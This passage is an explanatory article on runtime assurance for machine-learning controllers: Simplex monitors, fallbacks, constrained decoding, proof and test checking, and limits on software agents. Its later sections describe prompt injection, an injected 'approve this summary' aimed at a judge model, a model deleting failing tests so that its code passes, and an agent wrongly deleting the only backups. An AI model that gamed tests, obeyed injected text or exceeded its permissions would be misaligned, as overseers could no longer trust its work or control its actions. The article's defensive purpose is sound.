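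Limits can also contradict each other. One rule might require at least 1 unit of insulin with a meal while another allows no more than 0.5 because earlier insulin is still active. No dose satisfies both, so no final layer or correction can produce one. The designers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority or what fallback to use.

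## How is a machine kept safe when a model steers it?

A limit on each output can fail when a machine's condition depends on the combined effect of the model's past outputs. Suppose a network controls the valve that fills a tank, and the water must not rise above 100 cm. The designers clamp each command so that the inflow raises the level by at most 4 cm per second, and the network gives a new command every 2 seconds. From 60 cm, five commands at full flow bring the water to 100 cm and a sixth makes the tank overflow, even though each command is permitted.

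Closing the valve when the water reaches 100 cm would not help, because the valve takes 3 seconds to close. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the same problem with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but nothing can stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy every limit now from the smaller set of states in which the machine can go on satisfying them, given the strength of its brakes or engines. For a car heading towards a wall, the second set contains the states where

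speed² ÷ (2 × maximum braking) ≤ distance to the wall

A car travelling at 100 miles per hour that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 125 metres to stop. A monitor has to act while the car is still at least that far from an obstacle.

### The Simplex design

Runtime assurance is a way of building control systems so that safety does not depend on the main controller. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture of Lui Sha and colleagues, combines a high-performing but unverified main controller, a fallback controller verified to be safe, and a monitor that switches between them. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the monitor switches to the fallback when the main controller's next command would take the machine outside the *recoverable region* within one time step. This region is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine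 safe if it takes over immediately.

The unverified controller can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that this system contains no machine learning. Its conventional code for monitoring and recovery would work the same way if a network were flying.

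The evidence for safety concerns only the monitor and the fallback, so unlike the result of a known-answer test, it stays valid when developers retrain or replace the network. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless think runtime assurance should supplement some confidence in the main controller, not replace it. In their 2023 paper, they call runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove the properties of neural controllers.

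### The argument for safety, worked on a tank

In the tank, the fallback closes the valve. The monitor has to allow for the water that enters before its next decision and while the valve is closing:

highest level at which the network may act = 100 − 4 × (2 + 3) = 80 cm

The argument that this is safe has four steps.

1. The fallback works from any level up to 88 cm. The valve takes 3 seconds to close, during which the water rises by at most 12 cm, and a closed valve adds nothing.
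2. The monitor lets the network act only at 80 cm or below. The water rises by at most 8 cm before the next decision, so it is then at 88 cm or below.
3. If the level at that decision is still 80 cm or below, the network may act again, and step 2 applies again. If it is higher, the monitor closes the valve, and by step 1 the water stops at or below 100 cm.
4. A tank that starts at 80 cm or below is therefore safe at every later decision, however long the system runs.

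This argument assumes only one thing about the network, that its commands cannot raise the level faster than 4 cm per second. The clamp enforces that limit, so the two controls depend on each other. If the clamp allowed 10 cm per second, the network could act only up to 50 cm. If it allowed 2 cm per second, the threshold would be 100 − 2 × 5 = 90 cm. The network could then use more of the tank but could fill it only half as fast. Designers who want both a high threshold and fast filling can reduce the permitted flow as the water rises, as long as they allow for the time the valve takes to slow the flow.

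The 80 cm rule assumes the worst permitted command. Phan and colleagues also describe a monitor that simulates the actual command for one time step. Suppose the level is 84 cm and the network's command keeps the inflow at 1 cm per second. The level will be 86 cm at the next decision. The fallback works from levels up to 88 cm, so this monitor can accept the command. It makes fewer unnecessary switches to the fallback but needs an accurate model of the tank.

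The threshold also has to allow for the time the check takes. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a monitor for controllers whose safety calculations are too large to complete in advance. If a check can take up to one decision interval, the monitor has to look ahead by the stopping time plus two intervals. For the tank, that is 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 seconds, which lowers the threshold from 80 cm to 72 cm.

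The guarantee also depends on the physical parts. If the sensor can read 2 cm too low, the threshold has to fall by another 2 cm. A falsified reading can defeat the monitor altogether. If rust makes the valve take 5 seconds to close, water at 88 cm can rise to 108 cm.

Most machines are more complex than a tank, and Hobbs and colleagues explain that calculating the whole recoverable region in advance can be impractical for a complex machine. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe. The simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs, so a fallback that reaches safety quickly is easier to check. A car can end its fallback by stopping, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so it might end by circling in empty airspace.

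### Returning control and retraining

In traditional Simplex, the network stays off after a switch until someone turns it back on. A tank whose valve stayed shut would never overflow, but it would eventually run dry. The monitor can safely return control to the network at 80 cm, but if the level hovers there, the valve will open and close repeatedly and wear out. A lower threshold for returning control, say 70 cm, avoids this.

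Phan and colleagues added such a rule to their Neural Simplex design and tested it on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover can stop in 0.2 metres. With a safety distance of 0.2 metres and a centimetre for gaps between its sensors, it must stay at least 0.41 metres from the nearest obstacle at that speed. The monitor returns control to the network only when the distance is at least 0.81 metres.

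Their second change was to retrain the network while the fallback is in control. The network keeps producing commands, but the rover does not carry them out. Instead, the system simulates each command for one time step and trains the network with a large penalty for any that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. The monitor switched to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then ran each version of the network without a fallback from the same 1,000 starting points, ending a run if a command would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region.

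| Result of the run | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Time ran out | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

The retrained network still gave an unrecoverable command in eight runs, so the monitor remained necessary. For a while, it also ran out of time more often than the original network.

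The study also tested the design on simulated insulin delivery. A pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the fallback can only switch the pump off. The monitor must therefore predict whether glucose would stay within the safe range if the pump stopped after the next dose.

Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the insulin network. The monitor switched to the fallback in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The network gave an unrecoverable dose from all 1,000 test starting points before retraining and from none of them afterwards. All the patients were simulated, and the monitor predicted their glucose with the same kind of equations as the simulation. A real patient may respond differently, and the fallback may then start too late.

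Replacing a network's bad commands protects the machine during training, but it can also prevent the network from learning that they were bad. In another experiment, Phan and colleagues used two learning algorithms to train networks to balance a simulated pole. When they replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and trained on the replacement, the finished networks gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. When they penalised the original command instead, the networks gave none.

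*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) also recommends retraining the network, but on the fallback's own commands. This takes less computation because it needs no simulation. Phan and colleagues had avoided this method because a network that imitates a cautious fallback may perform worse.

### A fallback that nobody has verified

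For many machines, it is hard to prove that a fallback is safe in every state where it might take over. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof by checking the fallback's plans while the machine runs. Even a faulty fallback is then acceptable, because the monitor stores the last plan that passed.

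At each decision, the main controller produces one command. The fallback produces a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state where the machine can safely remain. The monitor tests the plan by simulating it or by calculating every state that disturbances could lead to. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one, and the machine carries out its first command and keeps the rest. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the old one.

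Suppose the tank is at 78 cm and the new plan is full flow for 2 seconds, then close the valve. The water can rise to 78 + 8 + 12 = 98 cm, so the plan passes. The machine runs the valve at full flow and stores "close the valve" as the backup. At the next decision, the level is 86 cm. The same plan could now raise the water to 106 cm, so the monitor rejects the plan and the machine closes the valve, following the stored backup.

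The safety proof shows that the machine always has a safe plan, whatever the two controllers do. It starts with a safe plan, only another safe plan can replace it, and the remainder of a safe plan is also safe. The proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second result about performance. If a safe plan still exists after every command from the main controller, the fallback always finds one, and the monitor always recognises it as safe, then the main controller stays in control throughout.

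In tests, groups of simulated F-16s started around a circle and had to cross it. Neural networks steering the aircraft without the monitor caused a collision. With the monitor, a group of 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled traffic at a roundabout. The proof assumes that the model of how the aircraft move is accurate and that a safe ending exists, such as separate circular paths that give people time to intervene.

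### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

A monitor can read a tank's water level from a gauge, but a network that steers by camera is harder to monitor because it is often used where the machine has no simpler way to find its position. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace in which a network guided an aircraft on the ground, estimating the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images. According to the project's page on *Assured Autonomy*, the platform was Boeing's Deep Taxi.

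Aviation software rules require developers to show that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Cofer notes that nothing in a network's code traces back to a requirement, so nobody can yet show this for one. The demonstration instead followed F3269, an ASTM standard for bounding the behaviour of unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to verify. Monitors check the complex function, and the system switches to a safe alternative when they detect a problem. The 2021 revision of the standard includes a machine-learning autopilot among its examples.

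The taxiing system estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline in three ways that did not use the network:

- The preferred method added up GPS velocity readings over time.
- A conventional vision program looked for the painted line. The system used its estimate when GPS was missing or less accurate, and also used it to correct the GPS position.
- If neither was available, the system added up acceleration readings from the last good estimate.

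A fourth monitor tested whether the camera image resembled the network's training data and helped determine when normal operation could resume after an intervention.

The system could order the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. It allowed for the distance the aircraft would travel while stopping, just as the tank's monitor allows for water that enters while the valve closes. Slowing down has the same benefit as halving the inflow. An aircraft moving at half the speed stops in a quarter of the distance, so the network can safely continue in positions where it would otherwise have to stop. Slowing down also gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which reduces unnecessary stops on a runway.

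To provoke errors, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no count of missed errors or unnecessary stops, so the demonstration shows that the design can work, but not how often. He also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network. They could for taxiing, because conventional programs can readily use satellite positions and painted lines.

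The group later worked on avoiding other aircraft. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a 2022 paper by Cofer and colleagues on a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with runtime assurance. Slides by Cofer (2023) report a mathematical analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis showed that the network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. A monitor that tracks both aircraft could respond in the oncoming case even if the reason for the network's failure is unknown.

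### Monitors for a landing camera

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well monitors detect the errors of a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They tested three kinds:

- An *operating-conditions monitor* checks that the aircraft is where the designers intended the network to work. Here that meant within three nautical miles of the runway and inside set ranges of approach angle, roll, pitch and yaw.
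- An *unfamiliar-input monitor* checks whether the image resembles the training images. It measured brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and entropy (a measure of variety in the pixels), and rejected an image if any value was extreme compared with those in training.
- A *model-behaviour monitor* looks for signs of failure inside the network. It recorded the values just before the output for correct detections in training and rejected an image whose values fell outside the recorded ranges.

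The researchers trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway, found one that was not there, or drew a box that overlapped the true one too little. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Missed errors | False alarms | Error rate among accepted outputs |
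|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors caught largely different errors, and together caught almost half of all errors. But they also rejected 39% of the correct outputs, so the outputs they accepted were only slightly more reliable than the model's outputs without monitoring. On these images, the first two monitors did little better than rejecting images at random. The operating-conditions monitor, for example, rejected 23% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the correct ones. The model-behaviour monitor was more selective, rejecting 20% of the wrong outputs and 8% of the correct ones.

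The results changed when the researchers added blur, fog, noise or excess brightness to the images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The unfamiliar-input monitor rejected every image, while the model-behaviour monitor caught only about one error in 17. The disturbance that misleads the network also affects the internal values that the model-behaviour monitor uses, which is a good reason to put the unfamiliar-input monitor first. But with a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the unfamiliar-input monitor missed about 85% of those errors.

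Dario and colleagues conclude that, with these monitors, the system is available too little of the time for safety-critical use. If a rejected image meant abandoning the landing, false alarms would make the system useless. If the aircraft could instead continue on satellite guidance for a few seconds, some false alarms would be tolerable. They evaluated each image separately and did not test a fallback, so their results don't show how often a complete landing would succeed. The results do show that the tank's guarantee does not carry over to a system that has to infer its position from images, because these monitors can only estimate whether the network has found the runway, while the tank's monitor can calculate whether the next command is safe.

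### Cooling data centres and other buildings

Cooling is an easier task for runtime assurance because temperatures change slowly and conventional controls already exist. In 2018, Google let neural networks directly control the cooling in several of its data centres, replacing an earlier system that only gave recommendations to human operators (Gamble and Gao, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, 2018).

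Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to networks in the cloud. The networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system estimated its confidence in each action and discarded those that scored low. From the rest, it chose the actions that would use the least energy within safety limits set by the operators. The local control system then checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

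The on-site check is useful even if it repeats some of the cloud limits, because it also covers instructions altered by a software fault or a bad connection. Operators could switch the AI off at any time, and the existing on-site rules then took over. The system also switched to those rules automatically if it broke a safety limit, and it did so gradually to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.

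Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Designers could use the tank formula to choose such a margin. Suppose a server hall must stay below 27 °C, can warm by 0.2 °C a minute under the weakest cooling the AI may choose, and needs 10 minutes to recover after the on-site rules take over. If the AI makes a decision every five minutes, it may control the cooling only up to a hall temperature of 27 − 0.2 × (5 + 10) = 24 °C. These figures are hypothetical because Gamble and Gao do not publish Google's limits or report how often the checks rejected an action.

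They report that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% lower at launch than before, and about 30% lower nine months later. These are the company's own figures, measured against past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the difference. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that critics objected to Google's earlier claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy from its 2016 recommendation system, because the claim lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it.

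Google later worked with Trane Technologies, which makes and manages cooling equipment, on two large commercial buildings. *Energy-Efficient Cooling* (2023), an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, describes the trials by Jerry Luo, Cosmin Paduraru and colleagues. For three months, the networks and the existing rules controlled the plant on alternate days. This was a fairer comparison than one with past years, and the savings were smaller, at 9% in one building and 13% in the other. Differences in weather and equipment between the days still made it hard to tell how much of the saving was due to the networks.

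A safety module blocked actions on a fixed list, such as chilling water below 40 °F. It also blocked actions that the networks predicted would lead to an unsafe state within 15 minutes, such as air below 45 °F. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that designers can guarantee limits on actions but can only predict whether future sensor readings will stay within limits. In these buildings, the same networks chose the actions and made the predictions, so an error about how the building responds could make a harmful action look both efficient and safe.

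The survey treats the trials as two field experiments, not evidence of lasting commercial use. Evidence from working data centres has grown since then. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that reported energy savings of 14–21% in a production data centre. Their controller learned from existing records, which avoids the risk of trying untested actions on live equipment.

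*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews ways to keep a data center within temperature limits when a model controls it. One system first learned to imitate an existing controller, and its actions were then corrected before they took effect. It broke the limits far less often than a system that was only penalized during training, and it still saved substantial power. Another used a separate temperature measure for each rack of servers instead of assuming a uniform temperature. A monitor that reads only the average temperature of a hall can miss one overheating rack.

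## How do the controls work on text, code and software agents?

A collision-avoidance network chooses among five advisories, but a language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token answers, so nobody can list the good ones in advance. Designers can still restrict the form of the text and check its content against any reference available for the task.

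### Constrained decoding

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and separate software, the decoder, picks one. In *constrained decoding*, the decoder first works out which tokens would break a required format. It sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a formula that amounts to

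new probability = old probability ÷ *Z* if the format allows the token, and 0 if it does not

where *Z* is the total old probability of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose a model has to output a command for a valve, and the format allows only "open" or "close". The model gives "open" a probability of 0.05, "close" 0.03 and all other answers together 0.92. *Z* is then 0.08. The decoder outputs "open" with probability 0.05 ÷ 0.08, or 62.5%, and "close" with probability 37.5%. The valve's control software receives a clear command, although the model gave the two commands a combined probability of only 8%. Much of the other 92% may have been answers such as "the pressure reading is missing".

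The format therefore needs an "unknown" option. If 0.40 of the 0.92 belongs to the word "unknown", *Z* rises to 0.48 and the decoder outputs "unknown" 83% of the time. BoundaryML's *structured outputs create false confidence* gives the example of a system that extracts data from receipt photos but receives a picture of an elephant. If the format has fields only for a shop, a date and a total, the model has to invent all three.

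The decoder can also record *Z*, since a low value may be a warning, like the 40-unit insulin dose that a cap reduced to five. But a low value may also be harmless, because a model that would have written "The answer is open" gives the bare word "open" a low probability.

Many programs exchange data as JSON, a text format with named fields. A *schema* lists the fields and the values that each may contain. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared six constrained-decoding systems on almost 10,000 schemas, most of them from real software. The best system supported twice as many schemas as the worst, so the guarantee of valid output depends on the software as well as the method. Constrained decoding can also make generation faster or slower. In one comparison, the model alone took 15 to 17 milliseconds per token. The fastest system took 6 to 9, because it filled in tokens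 that the format already determined, while another took 30 to 47.

Removing tokens one at a time can also change which permitted answer is more likely. Suppose the format allows only "open slowly" and "close fully". The model starts with "open" 60% of the time and follows it with "slowly" in 10% of those cases. It starts with "close" 40% of the time and follows it with "fully" in 90% of those cases. The complete answers have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.36, so "close fully" is six times as likely. But a constrained decoder still picks "open" 60% of the time and must then add "slowly", so it produces "open slowly" more often than "close fully". *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that try to restore the right proportions. These methods can only approximate the proportions because exact sampling takes too much computation.

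### Does a required format make answers worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format requirements significantly reduce a language model's ability to reason. On a set of school mathematics problems, asking for JSON with specified fields reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 76.0% to 49.3% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 86.5% to 23.4%. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score hardly changed.

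These figures come from instructions in the prompt, not from constrained decoding, and the falls probably have several causes. Software could not read about 60% of Claude's JSON answers to these problems because of errors, which may explain much of Claude's fall. The rate was only 0.13% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its fall needs another explanation. On a different task, using the provider's JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always wrote the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not improve the answer. On classification tasks, where the model chooses from a list, Tam and colleagues found that a required format often did no harm and sometimes helped.

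In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt, whose employer makes software for constrained decoding, objected that the study used different prompts for free and formatted answers. One of the prompts for formatted answers told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran three tests on one of the study's models, Llama 3 8B. Scores were slightly higher with an enforced format than without one: 78% against 77% in mathematics, 77% against 73% in joining the last letters of four names, and 44% against 41% in tracking shuffled objects. The largest difference, four percentage points on the last-letter test, is about six of 150 answers.

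Later studies separated the effect of the prompt from that of the decoder. Lee and colleagues gave ten models the same questions with no format, with a format requested in the prompt, and with the format both requested and enforced. In the six models with public weights, the request alone reduced accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. The request did not reduce average accuracy in three of the four commercial models. But GPT-5.4 nano, one of those three, scored 59.4 points lower in mathematics when the decoder enforced XML, another data format, and 2.2 points higher when it enforced JSON. Developers therefore have to test their particular combination of model and format.

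Some older or smaller models lose much more accuracy. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that JSON output reduced scores on hard mathematics problems by 12.2 points for GPT-4o, 28.0 for GPT-4o mini and 36.2 for a Claude Haiku model. XML had similar effects. When the researchers forced GPT-4o mini to answer through a tool call, its median output was 328 tokens, compared with 752 when it could reason freely, so it had less room to work out the answer.

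By contrast, Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding improved results by up to 4%. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it can't lower the probability of the right answer if the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same and the format allows the right answer. Under these conditions, the new probability is the old one divided by one or more values of *Z*, which is never greater than 1. In their tests, requiring exactly four letters in the last-letter task raised the score of one small model from 60.7% to 66.1% and that of a larger one from 86.8% to 89.9%.

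The proof treats an unusable answer as no better than a wrong one, but the difference matters for a safety control. If "open" is the right command for the valve, constrained decoding raises its probability from 5% to 62.5%, but it also raises the probability of the wrong command from 3% to 37.5%. Without the constraint, the receiving software would have rejected the other 92% of answers and could have used a fallback.

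Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured this effect in small models of the kind that can run on a phone or laptop. The main test used simple tasks with known answers:

| | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a usable form | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid format, wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

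Enforcement made almost no difference to the share of answers that were both correct and usable. It mainly turned outputs that software would have rejected into wrong answers that software would accept.

In another test, a model had to turn 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. Every entry had a valid format whether or not the decoder enforced it, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. All the incorrect entries produced with enforcement had the wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

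This seems to contradict the proof, because the decoder should have had almost nothing to remove if every requested entry was already valid. Perhaps the decoder accepted only one way of writing each entry, with spacing or a field order that the model would not normally use. It would then have blocked the right entry in the model's usual form.

Developers can avoid much of the loss by constraining only the final answer. In an earlier paper, *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), Nguyen's group lets the model reason freely until it produces a chosen token, then switches to constrained decoding. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer in ordinary text, then convert the answer to the required format in a second step. In either case, developers need to score the values separately from the format, as *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) does, because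 a correctly formatted calendar entry can still have the wrong time.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics allows a much stronger check on content. People or models can write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs have a Lean version, but OpenAI warns that results without one could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about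 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

Checking the rest takes expert readers. Techno-Science reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7, after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. The three withdrawals reflect only what readers found in about a day, so three in 722 is not an error rate. The manuscripts are also a selection, which International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes as the results the company judged significant enough to publish.

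Even a proof that Lean accepts may not answer the original question. Consider the twin prime conjecture, which claims that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A correct formal version is:

for every number *n*, there is a prime *p* greater than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime

If the translator leaves out "greater than *n*", the pair 3 and 5 trivially proves the statement for every *n*, and the checker will rightly accept the proof. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them.

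Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the original question. Lean cannot do this because the question is in ordinary language, but it is usually far less work than checking a long proof. If the model that wrote the proof also translated the question, a mistake in the translation is a shared error, because the proof will still match the statement. A translation by an independent mathematician is a better reference.

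A proof checker also cannot determine whether a result is new or important. The same model earlier produced a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to reach the result, and that writing and checking the Lean version took another 17. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for solving the problem, said it had "apparently" been solved but that the proof still needed analysis and verification. For the October release, OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians, who said their participation did not validate the results.

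### Tests, source documents and other models

Few programs come with a proof of correctness, so developers usually check code with known-answer tests. Suppose a model writes a leap-year function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. The function would pass tests for 2023, 2024 and 2026, but it wrongly identifies 2100 as a leap year. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

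Tests have two advantages over most references in this field. They can run in seconds, so developers can require new code to pass thousands of them before anyone uses it. They also check what the code does, not how it looks, so code can pass even if it solves the task in a way nobody expected. But because developers choose test inputs deliberately, passing every test does not bound the failure rate in use the way passing random cases would.

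A model that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both. For example, if it treats every fourth year as a leap year, it may write a test that expects 2100 to be one, and the code will pass. Tests written by people can contain mistakes too. Developers should also prevent the model from editing the tests, since deleting a failing test is an easy way to make the code pass.

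When a model summarises a report or extracts facts from a contract, its output can be checked against the source document. A program can check that every quotation appears in the document word for word. This catches invented quotations, but a real quotation can still mislead. If a manual says "the valve must never be opened above 80 °C", the words "be opened above 80 °C" pass the check and reverse the meaning. A program can also check that every number in a summary appears in the report, but this does not detect whether the summary has swapped the figures for two years. Some documents allow a further check because their numbers must agree, such as an invoice whose items must add up to the total. All these methods test only whether the output is faithful to the document, so an output can pass and still repeat the document's errors.

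Developers often use another language model to check whether a summary in different words has the same meaning as its source. This model can assess almost any output, including ones that can't be checked against a formula, test or document, but any second model is the weakest of the available references. The text under review can contain instructions that influence the result, such as "approve this summary".

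### Limiting what an agent can do

An *agent* is a language model connected to software that carries out its outputs as actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A person may notice an error in a text before relying on it, but a wrong action can take effect immediately. Restrictions therefore have to cover an agent's actions as well as its text.

With *typed tool calls*, the agent can act only by naming a tool and filling in its arguments, each of which has a type and often a permitted range. A calendar tool might require a date, an attendee and a length in whole minutes between 5 and 120. That range would have blocked the 180-minute meeting in Ray's test, but it would allow a 60-minute meeting when the user asked for 30.

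Narrow tools restrict an agent more than general tools do. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free up disk space for a database. It finds a folder called "active", assumes it contains backups still in progress, and deletes the contents. The folder held the only backups from which the company could restore the database. The agent had permission to run the command and wrote it correctly, so ordinary access controls would have allowed it.

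In this design, the agent cannot run commands. It fills in a form called an *execution contract*, which names the resource, the operation and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. In the sample contract, the agent proposes removing files older than 30 days from a folder of historical backups, on condition that at least one backup volume remains. This is much safer than letting the agent choose its own commands, but the condition doesn't guarantee that any backups survive, because a storage volume still exists after someone has deleted every file in it. As with a formal mathematical statement, someone has to check that the condition matches what its author meant.

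A *permitted-action list* sets out which tools an agent may use and what it may use them on. An agent that answers customers might be allowed to look up orders and draft replies but not to issue refunds. Designers also have to consider combinations of actions, since reading a private file and sending an email may each be harmless but together can leak the file. The system can prevent this by removing the email tool once the agent has read anything private. OWASP's *General controls*, guidance from a software security organisation, recommends that companies document which actions an AI system may never take on its own and build those limits into their technical policies.

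Some useful actions, such as making large payments or deleting data, are too dangerous for an agent to take alone, so the system can hold the request until a person approves it. Approval is most valuable before irreversible actions, because software can undo many others by restoring an earlier state, as a recovery block does. Designers can also make more actions reversible. If "delete" moves a file to a holding area for 30 days, a mistaken deletion is easy to reverse and the agent may not need approval.

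Every request for approval takes up someone's time. He and Yu assume a typical wait of 12 minutes for a busy operations team, and warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly. Reserving approval for a few serious actions reduces both problems.

### Why the limits must be outside the model

A developer can make a forbidden action less likely by writing an instruction such as "never delete backups" in the agent's prompt, but this doesn't rule the action out. The instruction is part of the model's input text, and other text in the input can counteract it. In a *prompt injection* attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an error message. The model receives the developer's instructions and the attacker's as parts of the same text and may follow either.

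Software outside the model can enforce a limit regardless of what the model writes. If the agent's account has no permission to delete backups, no output can delete them, even if an attacker controls every word of that output. The agent must also be unable to change its own permissions, edit the list of allowed actions or approve its own requests. Constrained decoding alone is not enough, because it controls only the form of a request. If the agent can write and run a script, the script may take actions that are not on the list.

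The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, lists insufficient checking of generative AI output as CWE-1426. According to the text reproduced by Mondoo, a security company, a product has this weakness if it uses a generative AI component whose outputs nobody can directly control and does not sufficiently check that those outputs comply with the product's security, content or privacy policy. The entry recommends running the component without special privileges and using separate components to monitor its output. It also suggests comparing outputs by meaning and training the model on good and bad examples. Restricting privileges is the most dependable of these measures because it limits the harm even when the model and the monitor are both wrong.

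### Certifying a change by several judgements

Fixed rules cannot cover every circumstance. For example, deleting old backups is sensible if newer ones work but disastrous if they don't. He and Yu therefore propose having several language models judge each change to a company's computing infrastructure before it takes effect.

The agent submits its contract with a record of the observations behind it. The system then calculates a risk score from ratings between 0 and 1:

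base risk = the largest of: reach × privilege, *γ* × irreversibility, *λ* × data sensitivity

risk = 1 − (1 − base risk) × (1 − *η* × uncertainty)

The operator sets the weights *γ*, *λ* and *η*. Suppose an agent wants to delete one backup, with a reach of 0.1, a privilege of 0.5, an irreversibility of 1 and a data sensitivity of 0.4. If *γ* and *λ* are both 0.8, the base risk is the largest of 0.05, 0.8 and 0.32, which is 0.8. If the uncertainty is 0.5 because some of the evidence is out of date, and *η* is also 0.5, the risk rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.85. Using the largest value instead of an average prevents a small reach from lowering the risk assigned to a permanent deletion.

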